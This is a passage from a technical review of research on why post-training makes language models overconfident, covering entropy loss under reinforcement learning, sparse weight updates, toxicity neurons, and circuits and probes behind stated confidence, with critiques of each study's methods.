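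The repair also improved the 2-epoch model, from 17.0 to 17.6, so the benefit isn't specific to extreme overconfidence. It also reduced the overtrained model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 31.7% to 18.5%, measured before reinforcement learning. A model that has lost skill may well become less confident in its answers, which would raise entropy without correcting anything.

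The evidence from entropy is weaker than the evidence from task scores. Liu and colleagues write that averaging recovers most of the token entropy and that entropy at the target positions rises "noticeably" after the reset, but they give no figures for either. They describe this rise as relative to the overtrained model. If the reset model had also been averaged, as in the full procedure, averaging may have caused much of the rise. The two models also differed most at the target positions to begin with, so almost any step towards the base model would have its largest effect there.

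They nevertheless conclude that a small, stable set of units governs the overconfidence. They point out that a few units score much higher than the rest, and that different prompts select many of the same ones. But a high score is weak evidence that a unit causes the overconfidence. It measures what the unit contributes in the overtrained model, not how much that contribution grew during SFT. The score also covers only one logit, so a unit that raised every token's logit equally would score highly even though softmax cancels its effect.

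It is also unclear whether the set is small. The 1% of units is selected separately for each target token, and the text does not give the combined total. If 90% of each selection were shared by all tokens and the rest were unique to one token, the total for 100 target tokens would be 0.9% + 100 × 0.1%, or 10.9% of all units.

The reset units clustered in a few layers and types of weight matrix, especially the key and value projections of the last several layers. These attention weights determine which earlier positions a head reads and what it copies from them. If this clustering reflects the real cause, some of the overconfidence comes through attention, which would count against an account based only on MLP neurons. But the key and value scores combine contributions from every earlier position in the text, while the other scores cover only the target position. If those contributions are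 added, a key or value unit could rank highly just because its score sums hundreds of them. The scoring also tends to miss entropy neurons.

Liu and colleagues did not compare their reset with a reset of random units, and they did not try the reset without averaging first. The most informative test would reset the top-scoring units in the overtrained model itself and compare the result with resets of equally large random sets from the same layers and matrices. This would show how much of the lost entropy depends on the top-scoring units.

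### Why rewards lower entropy

Reinforcement learning also lowers entropy, even without 32 passes over the same examples. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and code problems with checkable answers, without adding anything to keep entropy up. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

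They explain the loss with a short calculation. When the logits change by small amounts Δz, each token's probability changes in proportion to how much its own logit rose compared with the average. Putting this into the formula for entropy gives

$$\Delta H \approx -\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl(\ln \pi(a),\ \Delta z_a\bigr)$$

where π(a) is the probability of token a and the covariance is over tokens drawn from the model's own distribution. Entropy falls when the tokens that were already likely are the ones whose logits rise. Lowering the temperature is a special case. It raises each logit in proportion to its size, the covariance becomes a variance, and the result is the formula that Mattei and Loureiro proved for cooling.

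In reinforcement learning, the change in a logit depends on the advantage, which is how much better an answer scored than the model's average. In one algorithm, natural policy gradient, the change is proportional to the advantage. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, and an update shifts the difference between their logits by 0.1 in favour of the correct one. Entropy falls by about 0.022 nats, from 0.500 to 0.478, if the likely answer is correct, and rises by about the same amount if the unlikely answer is correct.

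These effects would cancel if likely answers were right only half the time. But a well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the questions where it gives its answer an 80% probability. The margin rises by 0.1 on the questions it gets right and falls by 0.1 on the rest, an average rise of 0.06. If the model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on new questions, it becomes more confident on all of them while its accuracy stays at 80%. Good calibration at the start therefore helps produce overconfidence later. Cui and colleagues similarly interpret the high covariance early in training as a sign that the model's confidence is well calibrated.

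The covariance stayed positive throughout GRPO training of Qwen2.5 7B, and its curve closely followed the rate at which entropy fell. It was higher on easy problems, where the model's highest-probability answer is more often right.

The proof that links logits to advantages assumes that each logit can be adjusted separately. In a real network, all the logits depend on the same weights, so an update that changes one token's logit also changes many others. The first formula holds for small logit changes in any softmax model, whether those changes come from a few neurons or from all the layers together.

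### The trade between entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues also found that a simple curve describes how accuracy R rises as entropy falls during a training run:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data, but hardly on the reinforcement learning algorithm. Curves fitted to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point.

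With made-up values of a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, accuracy is 22.8% when entropy is 1 nat, 33.5% at 0.5 and 40% at zero. Accuracy rises less over the second half-nat than over the first, and entropy cannot fall below zero. If it reached zero, the model would give the same answer every time with 100% confidence and be right on 40% of problems, so its ECE would be 0.60. Cui and colleagues did not measure calibration, and they measured entropy on the training problems but accuracy on others. But if the curve holds, a model whose entropy reaches zero before its accuracy reaches 100% must be overconfident.

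They caution that the relation may not be universal, because other teams saw different patterns with different starting models or training data from another source. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites work that traces the loss to training choices as well, including the variety of problems and the number of updates per batch of answers.

A small number of tokens seemed to drive the collapse, although larger groups of tokens also had large, opposing effects. At the first training step of Qwen2.5 7B, covariance averaged 0.003 across all tokens but 5.654 among the top 0.02%. The top half of tokens averaged 0.152, which contributes 0.076 to the overall average, so the bottom half must contribute about −0.073. The net fall in entropy is the small difference between these two effects. The top 0.2% of tokens contribute 0.006, which is twice the overall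 average but only 8% of the top half's contribution.

The balance is so fine that small interventions can shift it. One remedy that Cui and colleagues tested leaves about one token in 5,000 out of each update, chosen at random from those with high covariance. Another, KL-Cov, penalises changes to the probabilities of the tokens with the highest covariance. When entropy had levelled off in ordinary training, it was still more than ten times as high with KL-Cov. Average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

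PPO-style training limits how much one update can multiply a token's probability, which can hold back unlikely tokens that turned out well. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes raising this limit so that the probabilities of these tokens can grow more, which keeps entropy higher. However, *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that one design for controlling entropy often failed to prevent entropy collapse because it strengthened learning on tokens where entropy was already high.

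These experiments trace the entropy loss to particular training tokens, but this does not imply that particular neurons are responsible. The gradient from a single token reaches nearly every weight that helped produce the prediction.

### Sparse updates in every layer

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6 to 15% for SFT.

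"Unchanged" here means that two values differ by no more than 0.00001. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. A weight near 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006, so a smaller change may disappear when developers save the model. Weights smaller than about 0.002 have finer steps, so they can differ slightly in the published model and still count as unchanged. Larger weights that count as unchanged are identical in the published model, but training may have changed many of them by amounts too small for the format to record.

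In the two models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined layer by layer, every layer had a similar share of changed weights, and so did nearly every type of matrix. The exception was the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. If this includes the final normalisation, reinforcement learning did not raise confidence in these models by increasing that layer's gain. A large increase, such as by half, would be obvious in the stored weights, because the number format represents values between 1 and 2 in steps of 0.008.

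A sparse update can still affect many neurons. An MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 12,288 weights, counting both input and output. In the Allen Institute's version of this model, DPO changed 18.6% of all weights. If those changes were spread evenly, each neuron would have about 2,290 changed weights. Nearly every neuron could then behave slightly differently, even though more than four fifths of the weights stayed the same.

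The rank of the update is stronger evidence that DPO changed many neurons. Rank is the number of independent directions in a matrix. If DPO had changed the output weights of only ten neurons in a layer, the change in that layer's output matrix would have a rank of at most 10, out of a possible 4,096. The average rank of the changes across the model's matrices was 99.8% of the maximum. A change of that rank in an output matrix requires changes to at least 4,088 of the layer's 14,336 neurons.

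A nearly full-rank update could still have a simple effect, because rank counts every direction equally, no matter how little the weights moved along it. If 99.9% of an update's squared size lay along one direction and the rest were rounding noise, its rank would still be close to the maximum. Mukherjee and colleagues themselves cite successful reinforcement learning with LoRA, which forces the update to have a low rank. To test whether the change in confidence is low-dimensional, researchers would have to keep only the few directions along which the weights moved most and measure how much of the entropy change remains.

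Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training from the same starting point, but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. This worked at least as well as full training, with average scores of 41.9 against 40.3 for DPO and 72.2 against 69.8 for PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also scores intermediate steps. The share of weights that matched those from full training was 94.0% for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, and 100% for both with a tolerance of 0.0001. The significance of the perfect match depends on how many weights full training had moved by more than 0.0001, because the rest would match their starting values just as well. The trainable weights also ran through every layer, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that the changes are confined to a small set of neurons.

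When two DPO runs differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. It may be hard to trace a loss of calibration to particular weights, because a second run of the same training would alter many different ones.

### Sparsity and calibration

The difference between SFT and reinforcement learning in how many weights change depends mostly on the data. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 91.2% of weights stayed the same after SFT on the model's own correct answers, but fewer than 8% did after DPO on responses unlike those the model would have written. Text that a model already considers likely produces small gradients, so the weights change little. Penalising drift from the starting model made hardly any difference, with 69.8% of weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

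*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025), which appeared a few months later, reports nearly the same ranges, with 70 to 95% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 5 to 15% unchanged after SFT. It covers many of the same models, including the Allen Institute's, so it adds little independent confirmation.

None of these measurements involves confidence, but the Allen Institute's Llama 3.1 models allow a rough comparison. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the models' ECE on medical questions rose about twice as much during DPO as it probably had during SFT. DPO changed 18.6% of the weights, while SFT typically changes 85% or more. The number of weights changed in a training stage is evidently a poor guide to the stage's effect on confidence, which depends on what the changes do together.

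### How preference training reduces toxicity

A similar dispute arose in research on toxic language. Lee and colleagues proposed in 2024 that DPO makes a model less toxic mainly by reducing the activation of a few "toxic neurons", whose output weights promote swear words and insults. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested this with patching in four models.

The researchers trained each model with DPO on about 24,600 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. They also trained a linear probe to recognise toxic text, and defined the toxic neurons as the 256 whose output weights aligned most closely with the probe's direction in the residual stream. They then ran the original model on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic replies, with those neurons' activations set to their average values after DPO.

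The table shows how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity each intervention achieved. The last two columns are calculated from Yang and colleagues' toxicity scores.

| Model | 256 toxic neurons | About half of all neurons | Subtracting the toxic direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23.9% | 121% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.1% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.5% | 94% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.5% | 117% | 50% |

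The toxic neurons explained at most a quarter of the effect, with the highest share in GPT-2 Medium, the model that Lee and colleagues had studied. Under a stricter definition that included only neurons that clearly promoted toxic words, each model had between 3 and 59 toxic neurons, which explained 0.4 to 19.7% of the effect.

DPO shifted the activations of neurons throughout the network. After training, between 52% and 58% of them wrote less along the toxic direction and the rest wrote more, and the fall in toxicity was the net result. The third column of the table covers only the neurons that wrote less. The effect of patching them can exceed 100% because it leaves out the opposing changes in the neurons that wrote more.

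That column is limited evidence of how widely the effect is spread. Yang and colleagues chose these neurons because they had moved in the helpful direction, so patching all of them would be expected to produce a large reduction. The gap between 256 neurons and the 239,460 they patched in Llama is also wide. They chose the 256 by output weights, and a different 256, chosen by how much their contribution changed, might explain considerably more. In their safety experiments, Chen and colleagues ranked neurons by the change in activation and recovered over 90% of the effect with about 20,000. The toxicity results refute the idea that a few hundred neurons selected by their weights explain the effect, but they leave open whether the true number is in the thousands or the hundreds of thousands.

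The last column suggests that the change is low-dimensional, even though it is spread out. Subtracting a multiple of one direction from the final residual stream achieved between half and nearly all of DPO's reduction in toxicity, though this doesn't show that DPO itself works through that direction. Both the subtraction and DPO made Llama noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

Confidence could work differently from toxicity, because a few neurons have more influence over it. A neuron has to write along particular directions to promote an insult, while an entropy neuron can affect every logit at once through the normalisation. However, Du and colleagues also selected their ten entropy neurons by their output weights, and in the toxicity case this method missed most of the effect.

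The toxicity results also show how little each neuron needs to change. Every neuron's output weights after DPO had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with those before it, and in Llama the typical activation shifted by only 0.66%, yet the model's toxicity score fell by half. Yang and colleagues then imitated DPO without any training. They adjusted the activations of the 55% of neurons most closely aligned with the toxic direction or its opposite by 1% each, down or up depending on which way the neuron's output pointed. In all four models, this reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO had. If post-training raises confidence in the same way, comparing individual neurons would reveal almost no change in any of them.

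## Where stated confidence comes from

Post-training also raises the confidence that a model states when asked. The model produces this number by predicting tokens, as it does with any other text. It can give "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and then, a few tokens later, give "95" a probability of 0.9 as its stated confidence. The network computes these two probabilities at different positions in the text, and nothing in its architecture makes the 95 match the 0.6.

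Pre-training also does little to make a model's stated confidence match the probability it assigns to its answer. The log loss pushes the probability of "Canberra" towards the share of such answers that are right, but it pushes the stated number towards what people write when asked how sure they are.

Entropy neurons are a poor explanation for inflated stated confidence. They mostly rescale the logits, which can make the model more likely to answer "60" but can't change its top answer to "95".

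### Stated confidence before and after post-training

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured both kinds of confidence in six pairs of base and post-trained models. They measured stated confidence by having the model rate each of the four options in an MMLU question separately. The table gives the average ECE over the six pairs, calculated from their results.

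| Model | Token probabilities | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.062 | 0.393 |
| Post-trained, without chat template | 0.193 | 0.548 |
| Post-trained, with chat template | 0.220 | 0.608 |

The base models' stated percentages were much less accurate than their token probabilities. The format explains part of this gap. The four token probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so they average at most 25%, which is the share of options that are correct. But a model can state 90% for all four options, which would give an ECE of 0.65.

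Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call post-training the root cause of the miscalibration. This explanation fits token probabilities better than stated confidence, because the base models already had most of the error in stated confidence.

They also found that post-trained models stated, on average, 18 percentage points less confidence in the same answer when it appeared in the user's turn of the conversation instead of the model's. The gap was 27 points when the models stated their confidence by choosing from phrases such as "very high". Some of the overconfidence therefore depends on who seems to have given the answer.

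Stated and internal confidence are only loosely related from question to question. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.135 across 30 models and eight classification tasks. The correlation was slightly higher in instruction-tuned models than in base models (0.172 and 0.118), though the difference was not quite significant. The ECE of stated confidence was clearly higher in the instruction-tuned models (0.287 and 0.191).

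A weak correlation between stated confidence and token probability doesn't prove that they have separate causes. The correlation would also be low if a model calculated its stated confidence from its token probability but rounded nearly every score up to 90 or 100. Zhang and colleagues found that the spread of the scores explained much of the variation in how closely the two agreed.

### Rewards for high numbers

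*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang et al., 2024) compared two SFT models with their preference-trained versions, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO. On CommonsenseQA, the SFT models' stated confidence varied widely on a scale of 0 to 10, while that of the preference-trained versions clustered near 10.

They suspected the reward model, the network that scores responses during PPO. To test this, they took responses that people had preferred or rejected and made two copies of each, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a random score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave the more confident copy a higher reward, even when people had rejected the response. A DPO model, which can also serve as a reward model, had the same bias.

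This bias would directly inflate stated confidence if the training prompts asked for a score. But Leng and colleagues ran ordinary PPO on prompts that didn't ask for one, and the calibration of stated confidence still got worse. The responses would rarely have included a score to reward, so the inflation probably spread from something else. It may have spread from rewards for an assured tone, but they did not test this.

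One of their remedies changes the reward whenever the response includes a confidence score s, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$r = \hat r + w(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward for the response without its confidence score, $\bar r$ is a running average of such rewards, and w is 2. If $\bar r$ is 0.5, a response with $\hat r$ = 0.9 receives a final reward of 1.22 when the model states 90% confidence and 0.66 when it states 20%. A response with $\hat r$ = 0.1 receives −0.22 at 90% confidence. High confidence therefore raises the reward only when the response is better than average.

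Their other remedy retrains the reward model to give higher rewards when good responses state high confidence and bad ones state low confidence. On school maths problems, Llama 3 8B trained this way had an ECE 6.44 percentage points lower and accuracy 2.73 points higher than with ordinary PPO. Both methods use the reward model's rating of a response as a substitute for whether it is correct.

Preference training can also lower stated confidence. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) used DPO to bring stated confidence closer to token probabilities. Afterwards, stated confidence was 40 to 50% on most questions for Mistral 7B Instruct, shifted towards 0 to 50% for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, and hardly changed for Gemma 2 9B. The effect depends on the model and on the preferred responses in the training data.

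### Confidence stored after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma 3 27B works out its confidence only when asked, or does so earlier and stores the result. They intervened at the line break after the answer, where the network has no information yet about the confidence question.

Interventions worked best in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon just before the confidence score, which supports the idea that the model stores its confidence at the line break and retrieves it later. Kumaran and colleagues then blocked attention between positions, 12 layers at a time. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed the first token of the stated score in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% for a control position. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. The line break,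 in turn, depended on attention to the answer, mainly in layers 22 to 28.

The stored signal seems to be only part of the process. Most scores stayed the same when Kumaran and colleagues blocked this path. When they corrupted the answer and then restored the line break's activations, only part of the stated confidence returned. They describe storage as the dominant route but not necessarily the only one.

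They also tested whether the stored signal is just a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Intervening at the position that produces the first answer token did not change the stated score. This is good evidence that the model evaluates the answer again after writing it. However, the 10% may understate how closely stated confidence tracks the model's uncertainty, because an exact wording can have a low probability even when the model assigns a high probability to its meaning.

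*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examined what stated confidence predicts. Four instruction-tuned models answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, they chose whether to submit each answer or replace it with "I don't know". Confidence ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness, with a median AUROC difference of 0.13. For token probabilities, the difference was only 0.02.

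Token probabilities were also better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the ratings. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction linked to stated confidence changed how often the model withheld its answer. Kumaran interprets stated confidence as a measure of how ready the model is to stand by an answer. This fits the finding that models state higher confidence in answers presented as their own.

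### Accuracy signals that the number misses

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared the confidence a model states with what probes could predict from its activations. They tested linear probes on the base Qwen2.5 7B using new questions. One predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, with an R² of up to 0.55. Another predicted the confidence the model would state, with an R² of up to 0.85.

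The two probes used nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer. Two random directions in a residual stream of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.017. Miao and Ungar conclude that stated overconfidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit", meaning that the model has information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when it states its confidence.

The geometry alone can't establish this, because two perpendicular probes can still give correlated readings if the activations along their directions vary together. The angle also depends on how researchers define the directions. When Miao and Ungar instead subtracted average activations for low values from those for high values, the cosine reached 0.26.

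It fell to −0.63 when Miao and Ungar prompted the model for both a confidence score and a solution. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. However, they requested the score first and took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction to do both tasks must therefore have caused the reversal.

Their steering result is stronger evidence that the information is available. They used the accuracy probe to choose a target confidence for each question, then steered the stated number towards it. On maths problems, this reduced ECE from 14.9% to 3.7% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 35.1% to 3.3% in Mistral 7B. Fine-tuning can have a similar benefit. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports a correlation between confidence and accuracy of 0.04 before fine-tuning and 0.73 after, but the first figure uses confidence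 stated in words and the second uses confidence read with a linear probe.

### A circuit for overconfident numbers

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched for the components that push the stated number up. They studied Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, as well as MMLU and NQ-Open. The model first answered a question, then reported its confidence from 0 to 99 in a separate step. Just before it output the number, they measured its preference for high numbers over low ones:

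$$\mathrm{TSLD} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal H} z_c - \frac{1}{|\mathcal L|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal L} z_c$$

The target set logit difference (TSLD) is the average of $z_c$ over $\mathcal H$ minus its average over $\mathcal L$, where $z_c$ is the logit of the first token of number c, $\mathcal H$ contains six numbers from 70 to 99, and $\mathcal L$ contains six from 0 to 30. For example, if the high numbers have an average logit of 18 and the low ones 10, the TSLD is 8. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the TSLD. Changes in TSLD correlated strongly with changes in the stated number (0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama).

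Next, the researchers took questions the model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with the correct one. If the model's confidence tracked correctness, it would rise. It rose in some cases but fell sharply in others, and the researchers used only the cases with sharp falls to find the circuit.

They treated the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and whole MLP layers. Each edge carries one node's output to another's input through the residual stream. They scored the edges with Hanna and colleagues' method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. An edge's score is the change in the sender's output between the two prompts, multiplied by the average sensitivity of TSLD to the receiver's input at several points between the prompts. For example, if the output changes by 2 and TSLD rises by an average of 0.5 per unit of input, the edge scores 1.

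| Result | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Edges in the graph | 527,743 | 693,267 |
| Share in the top 3,000 | 0.57% | 0.43% |
| TSLD lost without them, PopQA | 78.8% | 74.3% |
| TSLD lost without them, NQ-Open | 74.9% | 74.1% |
| Top ten components found on all three datasets | 8 | 7 |

Zhao and colleagues preserved at least 70% of the effect by keeping only the top 2,000 to 3,000 edges, and the share levelled off above 85% as they kept more. Any two datasets shared at least eight of their top ten components. For comparison, they used the same method on the same Qwen examples to find the circuit that produces the answer. Its top ten components included about three of the confidence circuit's top ten (a Jaccard index of 0.18). A general tendency of the method to select the same large layers therefore does not fully explain the overlap between datasets.

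### The size of the circuit

The circuit can reasonably be called compact by number of layers, but not by number of neurons. On PopQA, nine of Qwen's top ten components are whole MLP layers with 11,008 neurons each. Together they contain about 99,000 neurons, a quarter of the model's MLP neurons. A few neurons in each layer might account for its whole effect, or nearly all of them might contribute.

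The share of edges is also less impressive than it sounds. Almost 98% of Qwen's edges lead into attention heads, because every head has three separate inputs. The 36 MLP layers have only 630 direct connections with one another, so the top 3,000 edges could include all of them. Removing 3,000 random edges would be a weak control, because almost all of them would lead into attention heads. A better control would remove random edges with the same number of each type as the top 3,000.

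The circuit may also be only the last stage of a longer process. Zhao and colleagues concluded that several early MLP layers in Llama only relay information, because replacing their outputs one at a time had no effect. But they replaced outputs only at the final token, and the two prompts differ only in the answer, which comes earlier. An early layer's output at the final token is nearly the same for both prompts, so replacing it doesn't test what the layer does at the answer. If these models store confidence just after the answer, as Gemma does, the test would miss the components that first compute it.

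Zhao and colleagues also tested what the circuit responds to by replacing Qwen's wrong answers. For example, when Qwen had given Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect", they replaced this with the true answer "politician", the equivalent "political leader", another wrong answer, "priest", or the irrelevant "board game". Across all such examples, the four kinds of replacement lowered TSLD by 7.7 to 8.7 and led to similar circuits. The researchers infer that the circuit responds to the answer the model gave, whether or not it is true.

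However, this doesn't show that the stated number is independent of the model's token probabilities. The model chose "architect" because it gave that answer a high probability, so a number based on those probabilities would also fall if any other answer replaced it. The cases in which the true answer raised confidence revealed a different circuit, dominated by attention heads, which shared none of the original circuit's top ten components. A model therefore seems to have more than one way of producing a stated number.

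### Testing the improvement in calibration

Zhao and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the top ten components with fixed averages on every question. On PopQA, Llama's ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.018. A model that always stated a number close to its overall accuracy would do just as well, so the drop alone doesn't show a near-perfect repair.

The Brier score helps to detect this. It is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model is right on a share a of the questions and always states c, its Brier score is

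$$a(1-a) + (c-a)^2$$

If a model always states the same confidence c, its ECE is the distance between c and its accuracy a, so a can be calculated from the two reported scores. The last column gives the accuracy calculated this way for Llama on PopQA. Steering subtracts a multiple of an overconfidence direction from each component's output instead of replacing that output.

| Intervention | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy if confidence is constant |
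|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed averages | 0.018 | 0.161 | 20.1% |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 | 17.1% |
| Steering, strength 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 | 20.1% |
| Steering, strength 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 | 20.3% |

The interventions change the stated confidence but not the answers, so the true accuracy is the same in every row. Three of the four rows imply an accuracy of about 20%, as they would if confidence were nearly constant. If Llama's accuracy was 25%, a constant confidence would score 0.188 at best, and a Brier score of 0.161 would mean that its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But replacing ten components with the same values on every question would probably make the stated confidence nearly constant.

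Steering at a strength of 0.5 gave a worse ECE but a better Brier score, so it probably preserved more useful differences between questions. Reporting AUROC before and after each intervention would show whether it did. The low ECE confirms that the components strongly affect the stated confidence, but it is weak evidence that changing them restores a good estimate of accuracy.

### Certainty as the default

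Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, found a sharp asymmetry between certainty and uncertainty in Qwen3-4B. They used short stories in which, for example, a pencil is hidden in one of three boxes. If the story rules out two boxes, the model should say the pencil is in the third. If it rules out only one, the model should say the pencil might be there. When the evidence was incomplete, the model still expressed certainty in 14% of its worded answers, failed to answer "I don't know" in 27% of cases when it had that option, and gave the top score on a five-point confidence scale in 80% of cases.

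Mazzaccara and colleagues used transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using many features, with only a few active at a time. Words such as "might" depended on a small group of features that were more active in uncertain cases, while words such as "is" depended mainly on features that were active in both certain and uncertain cases. They therefore describe certainty as the default and uncertainty as a sparse override.

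Interventions provide evidence for the override. Switching off the 20 strongest uncertainty features reduced the share of correctly uncertain answers from 99% to 0%, while switching off random features had no effect. Amplifying the same 20 features by a factor of 2.5 corrected 32 of 34 answers that expressed too much confidence in words. Tripling the features turned 30 of 82 unjustified answers into "I don't know".

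The evidence for a broad default is less direct. Switching off the 20 strongest certainty features left every correctly certain answer unchanged, so no small set of those features was necessary. But the researchers did not measure how many shared features they would have to remove to make certainty disappear.

The override hardly changed the stated numbers, and tripling the features corrected only one of 241 overconfident scores. In these cases, the model gave the top score an average probability of 0.95. At that probability, the top score's log-odds would have to fall by about 2.9 before the other scores together became as likely, so a real shift could leave the output unchanged. Still, changing the features that control the word "might" is evidently not enough to correct a stated number.

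Zhao and colleagues' circuit may be compatible with the broad default, because ten large components can contain thousands of features that each raise stated confidence slightly. Post-training could inflate stated confidence either by strengthening this default, a distributed change, or by weakening a small override, a localised change. Both studies used only post-trained models, so neither can show which change occurs.

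### Confidence circuits across post-training stages

No study appears to have traced these circuits from a base model through SFT and preference training. Zhao and colleagues suggest this comparison as a natural next step. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows models from base through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but it measures token margins and entropy rather than the circuits behind stated confidence.

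Miao and Ungar came closest with a steering experiment. They found a direction that controlled stated confidence in each base model, then added it to the activations of the instruction-tuned version. The table shows the average stated confidence in percent. A strength of 0.75 means the added vector was three quarters as long as a typical activation.

| Instruction-tuned model | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
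|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.6 | 86.5 | 88.4 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.4 | 85.8 | 87.8 | 95.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.6 | 50.0 | 63.2 | 90.2 |

These vectors are large enough to disrupt a model, but disruption alone would be unlikely to move confidence in opposite directions when the vector's sign is flipped. Post-training evidently preserved a direction that affects stated confidence, but this doesn't establish that post-training raised confidence by shifting activations along that direction. To test this, researchers would have to measure both models' activations along the direction on the same text, then set the post-trained model's values to those of the base model and see how much of the increase in confidence disappears.

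Other work compares training stages without identifying the components responsible. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, estimated which training examples influenced stated confidence. They compared examples similar to the question and answer with examples that only resembled a request for confidence. The confidence examples usually had more influence on OLMo 2 13B, while the question-and-answer examples usually had more on OLMo 2 7B. DPO or reinforcement learning increased the relative influence of the question-and-answer examples in two model families but not in the OLMo 2 models. They searched by shared words and kept only ten examples of each kind, so they may have missed influential ones.

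*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) compares models' activations layer by layer before and after training them to express uncertainty. The training was meant to improve calibration. In the version that learned to output an uncertainty marker during its reasoning, the late-layer activations diverged progressively from those of the original model. The comparison measures how similar the activations are, so it doesn't show which differences change the stated confidence.

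The Allen Institute's public checkpoints would allow a causal test. Researchers could give the SFT and DPO versions the same question and answer, then copy the SFT version's activations at the line break into the DPO version. If the DPO version's stated confidence fell to the SFT version's level, DPO would have raised confidence by the time the model stores it. If stated confidence stayed high, the increase would probably come from later components or from a route that bypasses the line break. Repeating the test with small sets of neurons would show how localised the change is.
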